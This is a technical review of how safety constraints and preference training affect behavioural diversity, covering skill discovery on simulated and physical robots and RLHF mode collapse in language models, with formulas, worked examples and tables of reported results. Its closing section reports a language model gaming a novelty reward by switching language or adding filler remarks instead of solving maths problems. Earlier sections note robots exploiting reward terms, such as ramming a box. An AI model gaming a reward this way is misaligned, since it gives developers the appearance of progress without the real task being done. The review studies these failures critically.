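People who want different things from a robot may still object to the same dangers. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use this overlap instead of asking people for safety rules. Their simulated users had different goals, such as different preferred speeds, but all strongly disliked the same unsafe behaviour. A network infers each user's type from a batch of their comparisons, and the agent learns a skill for each type. The skills vary with the users' goals, within limits set by their shared dislike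 of the unsafe behaviour.

A controller then combines the skills to maximise a new task's reward, which doesn't include safety. Lin and Brown compared two versions of this method against one that maximises a weighted sum of the task reward and a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. They measured safety cost relative to an agent trained on the task alone, and task reward relative to a method given the true safety limits. The table gives averages over six simulated environments.

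| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 146% | 100% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 82% | 5% |
| Skills from crowd preferences, two versions | 92% and 93% | 2% and 3% |

When one kind of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the skills' average results worsened by less than 2 percentage points, while the weighted sum's worsened by at least 10. The single reward model had learned the majority's goals as well as the caution that all users shared. On the Reach task, however, one version of the skills did worse than the weighted sum, with 17% of the task-only agent's cost compared with 10%.

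Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, a single reward model will rank every safe path above every unsafe one if the penalty for an unsafe step is large enough. For a path of L steps, the penalty must be more than 2L times the largest reward that any user's personal goal can give in one step. If that reward is 1 and the path has 100 steps, the penalty must exceed 200. This requires every user to care more about avoiding one unsafe step than about everything else on the path, but people often accept small risks to save time.

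Lin and Brown also reversed some of the comparisons at random to simulate errors in the answers. Safety got worse but task performance stayed about the same, so an engineer who watched only the task reward wouldn't notice the problem.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to name

Defining diversity by human categories can exclude useful behaviour that nobody foresaw. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation of SRSD, which learns only skills that are meaningful to people, but they argue that the restriction is desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour.

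The reply is strongest where an unfamiliar behaviour could do serious harm, because a robot near people should probably not try movements that nobody can describe. It is weaker where "irrelevant" includes harmless behaviour that has no obvious use yet. The damaged six-legged robot recovered with gaits that relied little on the leg it had lost. Someone labelling those gaits before the damage might well have dismissed them as irrelevant.

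How much SRSD would lose depends on how broad the names are. The diversity reward still applies within each named kind of behaviour, so hobbling could remain if the person counted it as walking. A broad name such as "moving forward" would allow many useful gaits that nobody had imagined. It would also include a robot dragging itself along on its knees, because clips are judged by the kind of behaviour they show, not by how well the robot does it.

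The labelling interface lets people name new kinds of behaviour up to a preset maximum, but the experiments fixed the number of kinds throughout training. People also see few of the clips in which a new kind might appear, because SRSD drops those that the predictor rates as likely to be irrelevant. If the simulated robots' label budget runs out after 200,000 steps, only the predictor evaluates anything they discover in the remaining 1.8 million steps.

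## Experiments on physical robots

The camera-based cheetah that flipped in over 70% of its episodes did no damage because it was simulated. A physical robot that explored in the same way could break a leg in its first hour. On hardware, a limit therefore has to hold during training as well as at the end, even though the policy and its predictions are least reliable during training.

Two studies of learning on real robots show the difficulty of exploring safely, although neither uses a diversity reward. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a software agent planned a turn that swung a robot's base into a cabinet, and an unusual arm posture drove another robot's elbow into a camera. The agent wrote a new rule after each accident, so the rules prevented only repeats. *ENPIRE* (2026) sets fixed bounds on the robot's positions and movements, and a trial ends as soon as the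 robot crosses one. These bounds work from the first step because they don't have to be learned, but an engineer must know where to set them.

Most skill-discovery researchers train a policy in a simulator and then copy it to a robot. URSA (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition) instead learns skills directly on the physical robot.

### URSA: learning skills on the robot itself

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* presents URSA and tests it on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The method extends QDAC, in which z requests certain average features of behaviour, and adds a safety limit:

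maximise V subject to ‖m − z‖ ≤ δ and C ≤ 0

V is the predicted task reward, m is the predicted average features, and C is the predicted discounted total of a safety cost. The policy therefore has to match the requested features to within δ and keep the cost at or below zero, and only then seek reward. In the main experiment, the reward was for moving forward, and the features were two numbers that a network had learned to compute from the joint angles and torso height.

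The real robot collected five hours of data. At 20 actions a second, that is at most 360,000 steps, far fewer than the millions used in most of the simulation experiments. URSA can learn from this little data because it uses DayDreamer, an earlier system that learns a model of the robot's surroundings and trains the policy on the model's predictions, each 15 steps (three-quarters of a second) long. Some of the robot's mistakes therefore happen only in the predictions, although the model probably needs data from real falls to predict falls well.

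QDAC needs a user to specify which requests are possible. URSA finds the possible requests by storing up to 4,096 features that the robot has produced and drawing new requests from near them. It stores features only from safe states. Once the store is full, URSA removes whichever feature is closest to its nearest neighbour each time it adds one, so the collection spreads out over time.

This filter controls what URSA asks the robot to do, but not which states the robot passes through on the way. The safety cost has to deal with those. URSA gives it priority through two multipliers between 0 and 1, λ₁ for matching the request and λ₂ for safety. The policy maximises

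(1 − λ₂)(1 − λ₁)·V − (1 − λ₂)·λ₁·(‖m − z‖ − δ) − λ₂·C

With λ₂ = 0.9 and λ₁ = 0.5, safety has a weight of 0.9, and the task and the requested skill have 0.05 each. At λ₂ = 1, the task and the requested skill have no influence. Like QDAC's single weight, both multipliers depend on the state and the request.

### What "a cost of at most zero" permits

The researchers defined the safe states by hand. In the forward-movement experiment, a state is safe if a score for upright posture exceeds 0.7, and the cost of a step is 0.7 minus that score. Upright steps therefore have negative costs and can offset a fall. Suppose the score is 1 when the robot is level and 0 when it lies on its back. A robot that spends 30% of its time on its back has an average cost of

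0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0

which meets the limit. The robot has little reason to do this, since it earns nothing for moving forward unless it is upright. But in this case the task reward discourages falling more than the safety limit does.

A second experiment, in which the user requests forward and turning speeds, closes the gap with a cost that is zero in safe states and positive elsewhere. The drawback of this stricter rule is that a cost that is never negative leaves no slack under the limit, so only prediction errors can push λ₂ back down.

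Neither version guarantees safety during training, because λ₂ rises only after the predicted cost exceeds the limit. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* shows how the average reward changed over the five hours but doesn't count falls or steps outside the safe set, so it's hard to say how well the limit worked during training. A person also had to bring the robot back whenever it left its training area.

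### Variety and damage

The researchers compared URSA with two baselines. DayDreamer learns a single way of walking, while DOMiNiC, by Cheng and colleagues, requires every skill to earn at least 90% of the best reward. In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as much of a grid of average joint angles as the baselines did, and ranged from gaits with the torso near the ground to agile walking.

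The number of skills accounts for some of this gap. URSA's target is 512 distinct skills, while DOMiNiC had eight. If each skill counts once, at its average angles, DOMiNiC can fill at most eight cells in each grid. The comparison shows that URSA produces a larger and more varied collection, but it doesn't measure how much variety DOMiNiC's limit removes when the two sets are the same size.

The damage tests disabled single joints, whole legs or pairs of legs. URSA then used the search method that Cully and colleagues developed for their six-legged robot, with eight trials to match DOMiNiC's eight skills. According to the paper's abstract, URSA beat every baseline in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones.

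In simulation, URSA did better than both baselines when an upper-leg joint failed, but when whole legs failed, DOMiNiC's stricter rule was more useful than URSA's variety. The researchers point out that some of URSA's skills rely on the same limbs, and that it keeps training skills that barely move alongside ones that walk well. With only eight trials, a large collection with many weak gaits may be worse than a small one with only good gaits.

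The URSA paper describes its results on the real A1 only in relation to DayDreamer. URSA earned more reward with no damage and did better in every damage case except a failed back-right leg. In one run with a failed left leg (back in the text, front in the figure caption), it recovered within eight trials. But each real result comes from two training runs, so the median is just the midpoint between them. DOMiNiC's advantage under severe damage, the result that most directly favours a quality limit over variety, comes only from simulation.

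### DOMiNiC: several limits, trained in simulation

Cheng and colleagues built DOMiNiC as an extension of DOMiNO for Solo12, another four-legged robot with 12 joints. The robot has six seconds to reach a target behind a box. DOMiNiC sets three limits, on reaching the target, gentle movement and style. Each limit has a multiplier between 0 and 1, and the weight on diversity is 1 minus the largest multiplier. If the multipliers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, diversity has a weight of 0.1, however well the skill meets the first two limits.

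The score for gentle movement is the product of five parts, which cover jerky commands, contact with anything but the feet, large torques, tilting and stalling. Four parts at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give 0.16, whereas their average would be 0.8. One violent movement therefore sharply lowers the score for that step, though it can still have little effect on the average over an episode.

All the training took place in simulation. With 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel, it took about three hours and 393 million steps, over a thousand times as many as URSA collected on the A1. The finished policy was then run on Solo12, which faced a box 1.4 metres wide and 18 centimetres high. Depending on the skill, the robot jumped onto the box or went round it to the left or right. An external motion-capture system supplied the robot's position, and the researchers entered the box's position in advance,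 so the robot didn't have to detect the box.

Cheng and colleagues studied the trade-off in simulation, where they tried near-optimality ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each limit and found that lower ratios gave more variety. Requiring good task performance and gentle movement also made the skills exceed the style limit, and the score for gentle movement was the hardest to hold at a moderate level. On hardware, they tested one policy with high ratios for the task and for gentle movement, and reported its paths but no success rate or count of falls. The test shows that one strict setting can transfer to a real robot, but they did not test a looser one.

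### Skills slow enough for a real robot

A distance reward causes trouble on hardware even when no skill is plainly unacceptable. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, found that nearly all the skills LSD and METRA learned for a simulated ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, were fast. They consider such motions too aggressive for most robots. The cause is the penalty on long journeys that LSD dropped from the older mutual-information objective. Atanassov and colleagues restored it, so that the length of z sets how far the robot should go. Their reward is

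1 / (1 + σe), where e = ‖N·(φ(s') − φ(s)) − z‖²

N is the number of steps in an episode and σ is a scale. Suppose N is 300 and z has a length of 30, so the target change in φ is 0.1 per step. A step of 0.1 along z earns the full reward of 1. A step of 0.167 gives e = 400, and with σ = 0.01 it earns 0.2. Under LSD's reward, the step of 0.167 would earn 5 and the step of 0.1 would earn 3.

The new reward produced both slow and fast skills. A real ANYmal reached two targets in succession and stopped at each, while LSD's robot kept overshooting in simulation. Slow movement didn't conflict with variety here, because a wide range of speeds is a kind of variety. The method also penalised energy use, jerky movement and unwanted contact. Atanassov and colleagues describe these penalties as mostly cosmetic, but also rely on them to discourage fast movements that φ doesn't capture.

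### A reward for standing safely

Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, divide the state into parts such as position and heading and choose a diversity reward for each. They add a style reward for standing in a stable posture. The policy takes the weights on all these rewards as inputs, so an operator can raise the weight on style at run time to bring the robot back to a safe stance. Separate penalties always apply for high torques, exceeding joint limits and flipping over.

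In simulation, they trained the ANYmal-D five times with the style reward and five times without it. The table gives the rate of forbidden contacts per step.

| Body part | Without style reward | With style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Shanks | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| Thighs | 4.04% | 0.03% |

The style reward heavily penalises these contacts, so the drop is no surprise. More interestingly, the skills also became easier to tell apart. The score for matching the requested direction of travel rose from 0.27 to 0.68, and the score for heading rose from 0.56 to 0.72. These scores measure how reliably the robot follows z, not how varied its skills are, so they don't show that safety increased variety.

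The choice of diversity reward also affected safety. Cathomen and colleagues trained controllers to cross rough simulated ground using different sets of skills, all learned with the style reward and penalties. With METRA's skills, 38% of episodes ended with the robot's body hitting something. With DIAYN's skills, none did, but the robot reached only 3% of its goals. When METRA was used for position and DIAYN for heading, 1% of episodes ended in a collision and the robot reached 80% of its goals, though this success rate varied widely.

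The real ANYmal-D ran the skills without further training. An operator made it walk while pitching and turn while crouching, but the researchers give no measurements from these tests. When they rewarded variety in the position of a box, the simulated robot learned to move the box by ramming it, a skill they would not want on hardware.

A rule about how a robot should move can also remove useful behaviour. Cathomen and colleagues trained on mirrored copies of each movement so that skills to the left and right would match. This made the skills easier to command, but it stopped the robot from learning to lift individual feet. Without mirroring, it learned to lift one foot but not the others. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) instead builds symmetry into the policy network and tests this on a simulated ant and quadruped.

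In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) add penalties for torque, jerky movement and collisions to a version of DIAYN's reward. They use separate discriminators for the robot's velocity, tilt and joints. In simulation, 100 skills covered 58.7% of the range of velocities and tilts, compared with 49.6% for the best single discriminator. One discriminator given all the readings earned reward fastest but covered only 22.2%, since most of its skills stood still in different poses.

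At the published weights, each collision subtracts 1 from the reward per step, while a perfectly recognisable skill receives ln 100, or about 4.6. A skill could therefore collide at every step and still gain reward overall if the collision made it recognisable. Cui and colleagues report that the skills ran reliably on a real A1, but they give no hardware measurements and kept the penalty weight fixed throughout.

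### Variety that disappears during training

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses diversity only to help find a solution to the task. Its method, SDAX, adds METRA's reward to a task reward and adjusts the weight on diversity to maximise the task reward alone. The weight rises when a policy update that increases diversity would also increase the task reward, and falls when such an update would reduce the task reward.

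On a simulated leaping task, a diversity weight that started at 10 and gradually fell outperformed four fixed weights between 0.01 and 10. The share of randomly chosen skills that could make the leap rose from 43% to 97% as the skills converged on similar behaviour. A physical A1 robot then leapt over a gap.

Rho and colleagues call this convergence a "positive collapse", because any z now solves the task. The same convergence would have been a loss for the damaged A1. If approval replaced the task reward, SDAX would maintain variety only while it helped the agent find approved behaviour, not to preserve several approved alternatives.

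### Human judgement on hardware

Engineers wrote the safe sets, style rewards and penalties for these experiments, and none of the robots learned from human preference feedback. The experiments therefore test whether a robot can keep its behaviour diverse while following predefined rules.

Training a physical robot with a method like HaSD would be slow and risky. HaSD used at least five million steps with simulated robots, which would take about 69 hours at URSA's 20 steps a second. For the first 150,000 steps, or about two hours, it explored using only the diversity reward, and human feedback had no effect. A real robot would need protection during that time, such as the fixed bounds in *ENPIRE*.

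URSA suggests learning the boundary of the safe set from data instead of defining it in advance. People could supply that data by labelling postures as safe or unsafe, much as COLLIE's labellers judged clips. But the data would have to include unsafe postures, and collecting those would mean using a simulator or letting the robot fall.

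## Language models: training experiments and samples from released models

A language model can produce a bad answer without breaking anything, so researchers can train it on human judgements far more freely than they can train a robot. The model is the policy. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Most language models have no input like z and no diversity reward, so their variety comes from these random draws. Training them to give approved answers can reduce that variety.

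### What the reward does to the range of answers

Developers first train a model to imitate text, which gives the reference model, π_ref. They then train a copy of it, π, on a reward r. When r comes from human comparisons, the approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual objective is

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. A low β gives the reward more influence, so 1/β plays the part of the alignment weight α. The best policy is

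π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r and putting the result into the objective turns it into

β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The solution is the same as in the earlier entropy-weighted model, except that the reference model replaces the uniform starting point.

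Suppose someone asks a model for a metaphor about time, and the model has four possible answers. People like three of them, though they like the one comparing time to a weaver slightly less than the other two, and they reject the fourth, which is an insult.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | At β = 1 | At β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 1.0 | 46.1% | 88.4% |
| Weaver | 40% | 0.9 | 41.7% | 0.6% |
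| Glacier | 5% | 1.0 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Insult | 15% | 0 | 6.4% | effectively 0% |

At β = 1, the model still insults the user in 6.4% of its answers. At β = 0.02, the insult disappears, but nearly every weaver does too. A reward gap of 0.1 becomes odds of 148 to 1 at this β, as it does in the entropy-weighted model at a weight of 50. In this example, β = 0.1 would be a better choice, with the weaver at 24.6% and the insult at about 0.001%.

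The glacier answer earns the same reward as the river answer, so it stays eight times rarer at every β, as it was in the reference model. Training may also miss it. If the program samples eight answers per prompt, about two-thirds of the batches at the start of training won't include the glacier answer, and training can't reinforce an answer the model hasn't given.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

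Researchers disagree about what causes this loss of variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty keeps an answer's probability above zero if it was above zero in the reference model, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be tiny. At β = 0.02, the insult's probability is above zero but less than 10⁻²². A user who reads only a few answers won't benefit from an acceptable answer that rare.

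*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the cause in E[r] itself and treats the KL penalty as a force that merely opposes it. By contrast, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the penalty, because it does two jobs with one weight:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[ln π_ref]

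H(π) rewards the model for spreading its answers out, and E[ln π_ref] rewards it for giving answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. The two accounts are compatible. The reward concentrates the answers, and raising β to spread them out again also pulls the model back towards the reference model's bad outputs, such as the insult.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that at common settings the policy that maximises the objective concentrates its answers on one or a few kinds (mode collapse), so a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that policy. This applies particularly to tasks such as mathematics, where every correct answer has the same reward. In those tasks, the best policy keeps the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers as they were in the reference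 model.

### Diversity before and after RLHF

The formula describes the best policy, which training may not reach. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured the diversity of trained models' outputs. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version only to imitate example summaries, and made another by training that version further with RLHF at β = 0.05. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared the summaries by wording, by similarity of meaning (measured with a second network), and by how often they contradicted one another.

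RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. It made no meaningful difference to how much those summaries contradicted each other, which is unsurprising, since good summaries of one post should agree. Summaries of different posts also became a little more alike, which suggests that the model had settled into a general style. Using a reward model doesn't by itself cause this. When Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the imitation model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, the variety of wording and meaning across posts was similar to or higher than the imitation model's.

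Kirk and colleagues also tried raising the penalty weight β to recover some variety. This lowered performance, as they expected, but it also lowered the variety among summaries of the same post. That can't hold for every β, because a large enough penalty would return the model to the more varied reference model, but it shows that raising β can't be relied on to increase diversity. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, they found no meaningful differences in diversity, possibly because their measures work best on short texts.

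Variety across prompts should be measured separately from variety within each prompt. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues trained language models to act over several turns and found that a model's reasoning could look varied for each input while following fixed templates unrelated to the input. Entropy, which is usually used to detect collapse, stayed stable.

### A separate weight for entropy

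Slocum and colleagues split the penalty's two jobs and gave each its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

E[r] + τ·H(π) + β·E[ln π_ref]

Here τ is the weight on entropy, which their paper writes as α. The best policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/τ) · exp(r(y)/τ)

Setting τ equal to β gives the ordinary objective again. In the metaphor example, keeping β at 0.02 and raising τ to 0.2 gives the river 41.2%, the weaver 25.0%, the glacier 33.5% and the insult 0.25%. All three acceptable answers are common again, including the glacier, because the exponent β/τ weakens the reference model's preferences as well. Raising τ to 1 makes the three almost equal but gives the insult 11.2%, because the entropy term spreads probability over all answers, including those people don't accept.

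The method also changes how often a model gives each answer when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and the model is initially equally likely to give either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in reward is ln 4. The ordinary objective at β = 0.1 raises the 4 to 1 odds to the tenth power, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Doubling τ to 0.2 still gives 99.9%. The model reproduces the 80% and 20% split only at τ = 1. Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so even a weak preference can have a large effect. If 55% of people prefer one of two synonyms, the model uses it 88% of the time at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.01 the odds in favour of that synonym are about 500 million to one.

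Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. They compared it with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same best policy as the ordinary objective. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. When asked for stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia, while the Soft Preference Learning model varied the doctor's name and gender and the choice of relative.

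Soft Preference Learning offered better trade-offs than DPO with increased randomness in all nine plots comparing three measures of quality with three of diversity. In six of the nine, it also beat every alternative way of sampling from the DPO model. Greater diversity still reduced quality once τ was high enough, and the best settings lay between the ordinary objective and proportional representation.

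A possible reason is that raters sometimes disagree because of mistakes rather than differences in taste. Raters disagreed on 37% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. A model that represented every rater in proportion would also reproduce their mistakes.

On the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning's more varied answers made it 10% more likely than DPO to find a correct solution within 128 attempts. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works.

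### Giving acceptable answers equal chances

Raising entropy makes the insult more likely as well as the glacier answer. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward for good answers only. Two answers have the same probability under the best policy when r(y) + β·ln π_ref(y) is the same for both. At β = 0.02, a reward bonus of 0.02 × ln 8, or about 0.042, therefore makes the glacier answer as likely as the river answer.

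GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, picks a good answer that has a high probability under the reference model and raises the rewards of the other good answers so that they become equally likely. If the river, weaver and glacier all count as good, each gets about a third of the probability, and the probability of the insult remains negligible. They report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

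MARA's results depend on which answers the reward model scores as good. Suppose a harmful answer starts at 0.1% and the reward model wrongly scores it 1. Under the ordinary objective at β = 0.02, it would appear only about 0.2% of the time, because the reference model rarely produces it. MARA would raise it to 25%, an equal share with the other three. Under the ordinary objective, a low starting probability keeps unusual good answers rare, but it also limits the damage from errors in the reward model.

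*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. A good answer with a probability of 0.1 then counts eight times as much as an equally good one at 0.8, so rare answers catch up. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, this gives the river and glacier 34.5% each, the weaver 31.0% and the insult 0%.

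The result is attractive as long as every unacceptable answer scores exactly zero. If the insult scored 0.1, it would appear 3.3% of the time, and a hundred different insults with that score would make up 78% of the answers. Making probability proportional to reward is therefore badly suited to cases where rejected answers outnumber approved ones, unless a threshold first sets the rewards of rejected answers to zero.

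Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, replace the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model. These keep training the model on the reference model's original range of solutions. They report that this improved both accuracy and the chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts, in mathematics and in writing database queries. GX-Chen and colleagues are more cautious. They found that reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which researchers often expect to preserve variety, can also lead to a concentrated policy, and that the penalty's strength and the scale of the rewards matter more than its direction.

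In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) start from a different idea, that variety is the rational response to not knowing which reward is right. If it's unclear whether a user wants a sad story or a funny one, it makes sense for a model to produce both. They control variety through the spread of possible rewards, and argue that this doesn't reduce expected reward. The reasoning suits uncertainty about taste better than uncertainty about harm, because when it's unclear whether an answer is dangerous, giving it some of the time doesn't obviously solve the problem.

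### Rewarding answers that differ in meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which, unlike these methods, checks whether answers differ from each other and rewards those that do. It draws eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human labels decides which mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug" and the other two are each different, the first two score 2/3 and the others score 1. The method multiplies this number by a quality score from a reward model.

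Li and colleagues compared DARLING with GRPO, a standard method that raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt. They trained two Llama chat models on 10,000 real user prompts. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, and the average number of distinct answers to prompts from NoveltyBench, which measures variety.

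| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Training the smaller model for quality alone removed more than half of its distinct answers, while DARLING kept them and improved quality further. Part of DARLING's quality gain comes from dropping a step in GRPO that rescales the rewards for each prompt. Dropping that step alone raised GRPO's win rate to 52.6%, which leaves 2.6 points of DARLING's 6.5-point gain over GRPO for the diversity reward. The same change raised GRPO's distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28, so most of the gain in variety comes from the diversity reward. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1% and GRPO 33.9%,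 a difference within the margin of error.

Adding the two rewards worked almost as well as multiplying them. The sum gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers. Li and colleagues had first put both rewards on the same scale, which removes the main difficulty with a weighted sum. They prefer the product because it needs no weight. But multiplying can shrink a penalty, as it can with desirability scores. A bad answer with a quality score of −2 receives a reward of −0.67 if only a third of the other answers differ from it.

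*DARL* (2026) uses an adjustable weight on its diversity reward and limits how far the model may explore. Every positive weight tested gave better average performance than a weight of zero, but the benefit shrank as the weight grew. Loosening the exploration limit slightly from its default also helped.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and checked the final answers automatically. With the smaller model, DARLING raised the average success rate on a single attempt from 23.4% to 26.9%, and the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%. They treat the 128-attempt figure as a measure of variety, but it can rise even if the model always uses the same approach. For example, if the model's success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 2%, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from 72% to 92%.

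*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only correct solutions. GRPO lowered a Qwen-2.5 model's score for varied wording from 0.45 to 0.29 on a set of school mathematics problems and from 0.55 to 0.47 on harder olympiad problems. The model lost variety among acceptable answers, as in the weaver and glacier examples.

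### Settings that a user can change at run time

The simplest way to increase diversity is to raise the model's temperature, t, which needs no new training. Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. This works well for one-token answers but badly for long text, because a single nonsensical token can spoil a sentence. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsensical, a 100-token text has a 90% chance of containing no such tokens. If a higher temperature raises the chance per token to 1%, this falls to 37%.

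At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's doctor stories became more varied but contained many strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning acts like a temperature on whole answers instead of tokens, and it keeps the answers in the same order of likelihood. But developers have to choose τ before training, whereas a user can change the token temperature for every request.

Training still determines which combinations of quality and variety a user can reach by changing a run-time setting. Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 for models trained with GRPO and with DARLING. At both model sizes, DARLING gave better combinations of quality and variety. Raising the temperature also increases variety without regard to quality, so a user who raises it to see more metaphors may also see more insults.

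### Samples from released models

Several studies look for lost variety in models that people already use. The largest is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, such as for slogans or stories, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, which answered each one 50 times. To measure how similar two answers were, the researchers used a separate network to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to get a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

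In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers formed two groups when plotted, a large one about rivers and a small one about weavers.

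In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this. They put the request about time to 15 newer models and labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest included sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers. They also obtained some of the original answers, from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of those and weaving in only 3.3%, so the data contain one dominant idea and many rare ones instead of two groups. Much of the variety in the newer answers came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

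Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that answers to the same request score as similar even when their ideas differ. Two slogans for the same phone case, for example, will share a subject, a format and many words. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so these data can't show whether people would have been more varied.

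The two groups also differ on remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. They took this as a reason to consider training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase variety, and that changing the prompt reliably does. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes training as one part of a broader solution.

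### Why samples can't identify a training weight

Even a perfect measurement of sameness wouldn't reveal its cause. Under the KL-regularised objective, the odds of one answer against another depend on two things:

ln(final odds) = ln(starting odds) + (difference in reward) / β

Suppose a released model compares time to a river nine times as often as to anything else. The reference model may already have preferred rivers by 9 to 1, with no difference in reward. Or it may have had no preference, and the reward for rivers was higher by β ln 9, which is about 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 0.022 at β = 0.01. The answers are the same in all three cases, but a developer who wanted more variety would have to change the reference model in the first case and could change β or the reward in the other two.

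Released models also differ in their training text, the people who rated their answers and the hidden instructions they receive, much of which companies don't publish. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, and suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible explanations. Before Li and colleagues added any training, the larger Llama model gave 2.95 distinct answers and the smaller one 5.28, but these numbers don't show whether size, data or reward training caused the difference.

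Only an experiment that changes one thing at a time can separate these causes. Kirk and colleagues compared the same model before and after RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues varied the entropy weight while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Samples from released models are still useful for showing how much the answers users receive resemble each other. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* shows that imitation training and reward training affected the variety of single tokens and of whole answers differently, so the training stages need separate tests.

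### Wording, ideas and values

Two answers can express the same idea in different words, and a model can offer many ideas that all reflect one set of values. A method that increases variety in wording, ideas or values may do little to increase the other two.

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing DARLING's classifier with a reward for sequences of four tokens that appear in no other answer. Quality on general prompts stayed about the same, but the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how difficult the problem was. These changes varied the wording without helping to solve the problem, much as DIAYN's ant took different poses without going anywhere. The model's single-attempt success rate was 22.5%, lower than with no diversity reward.

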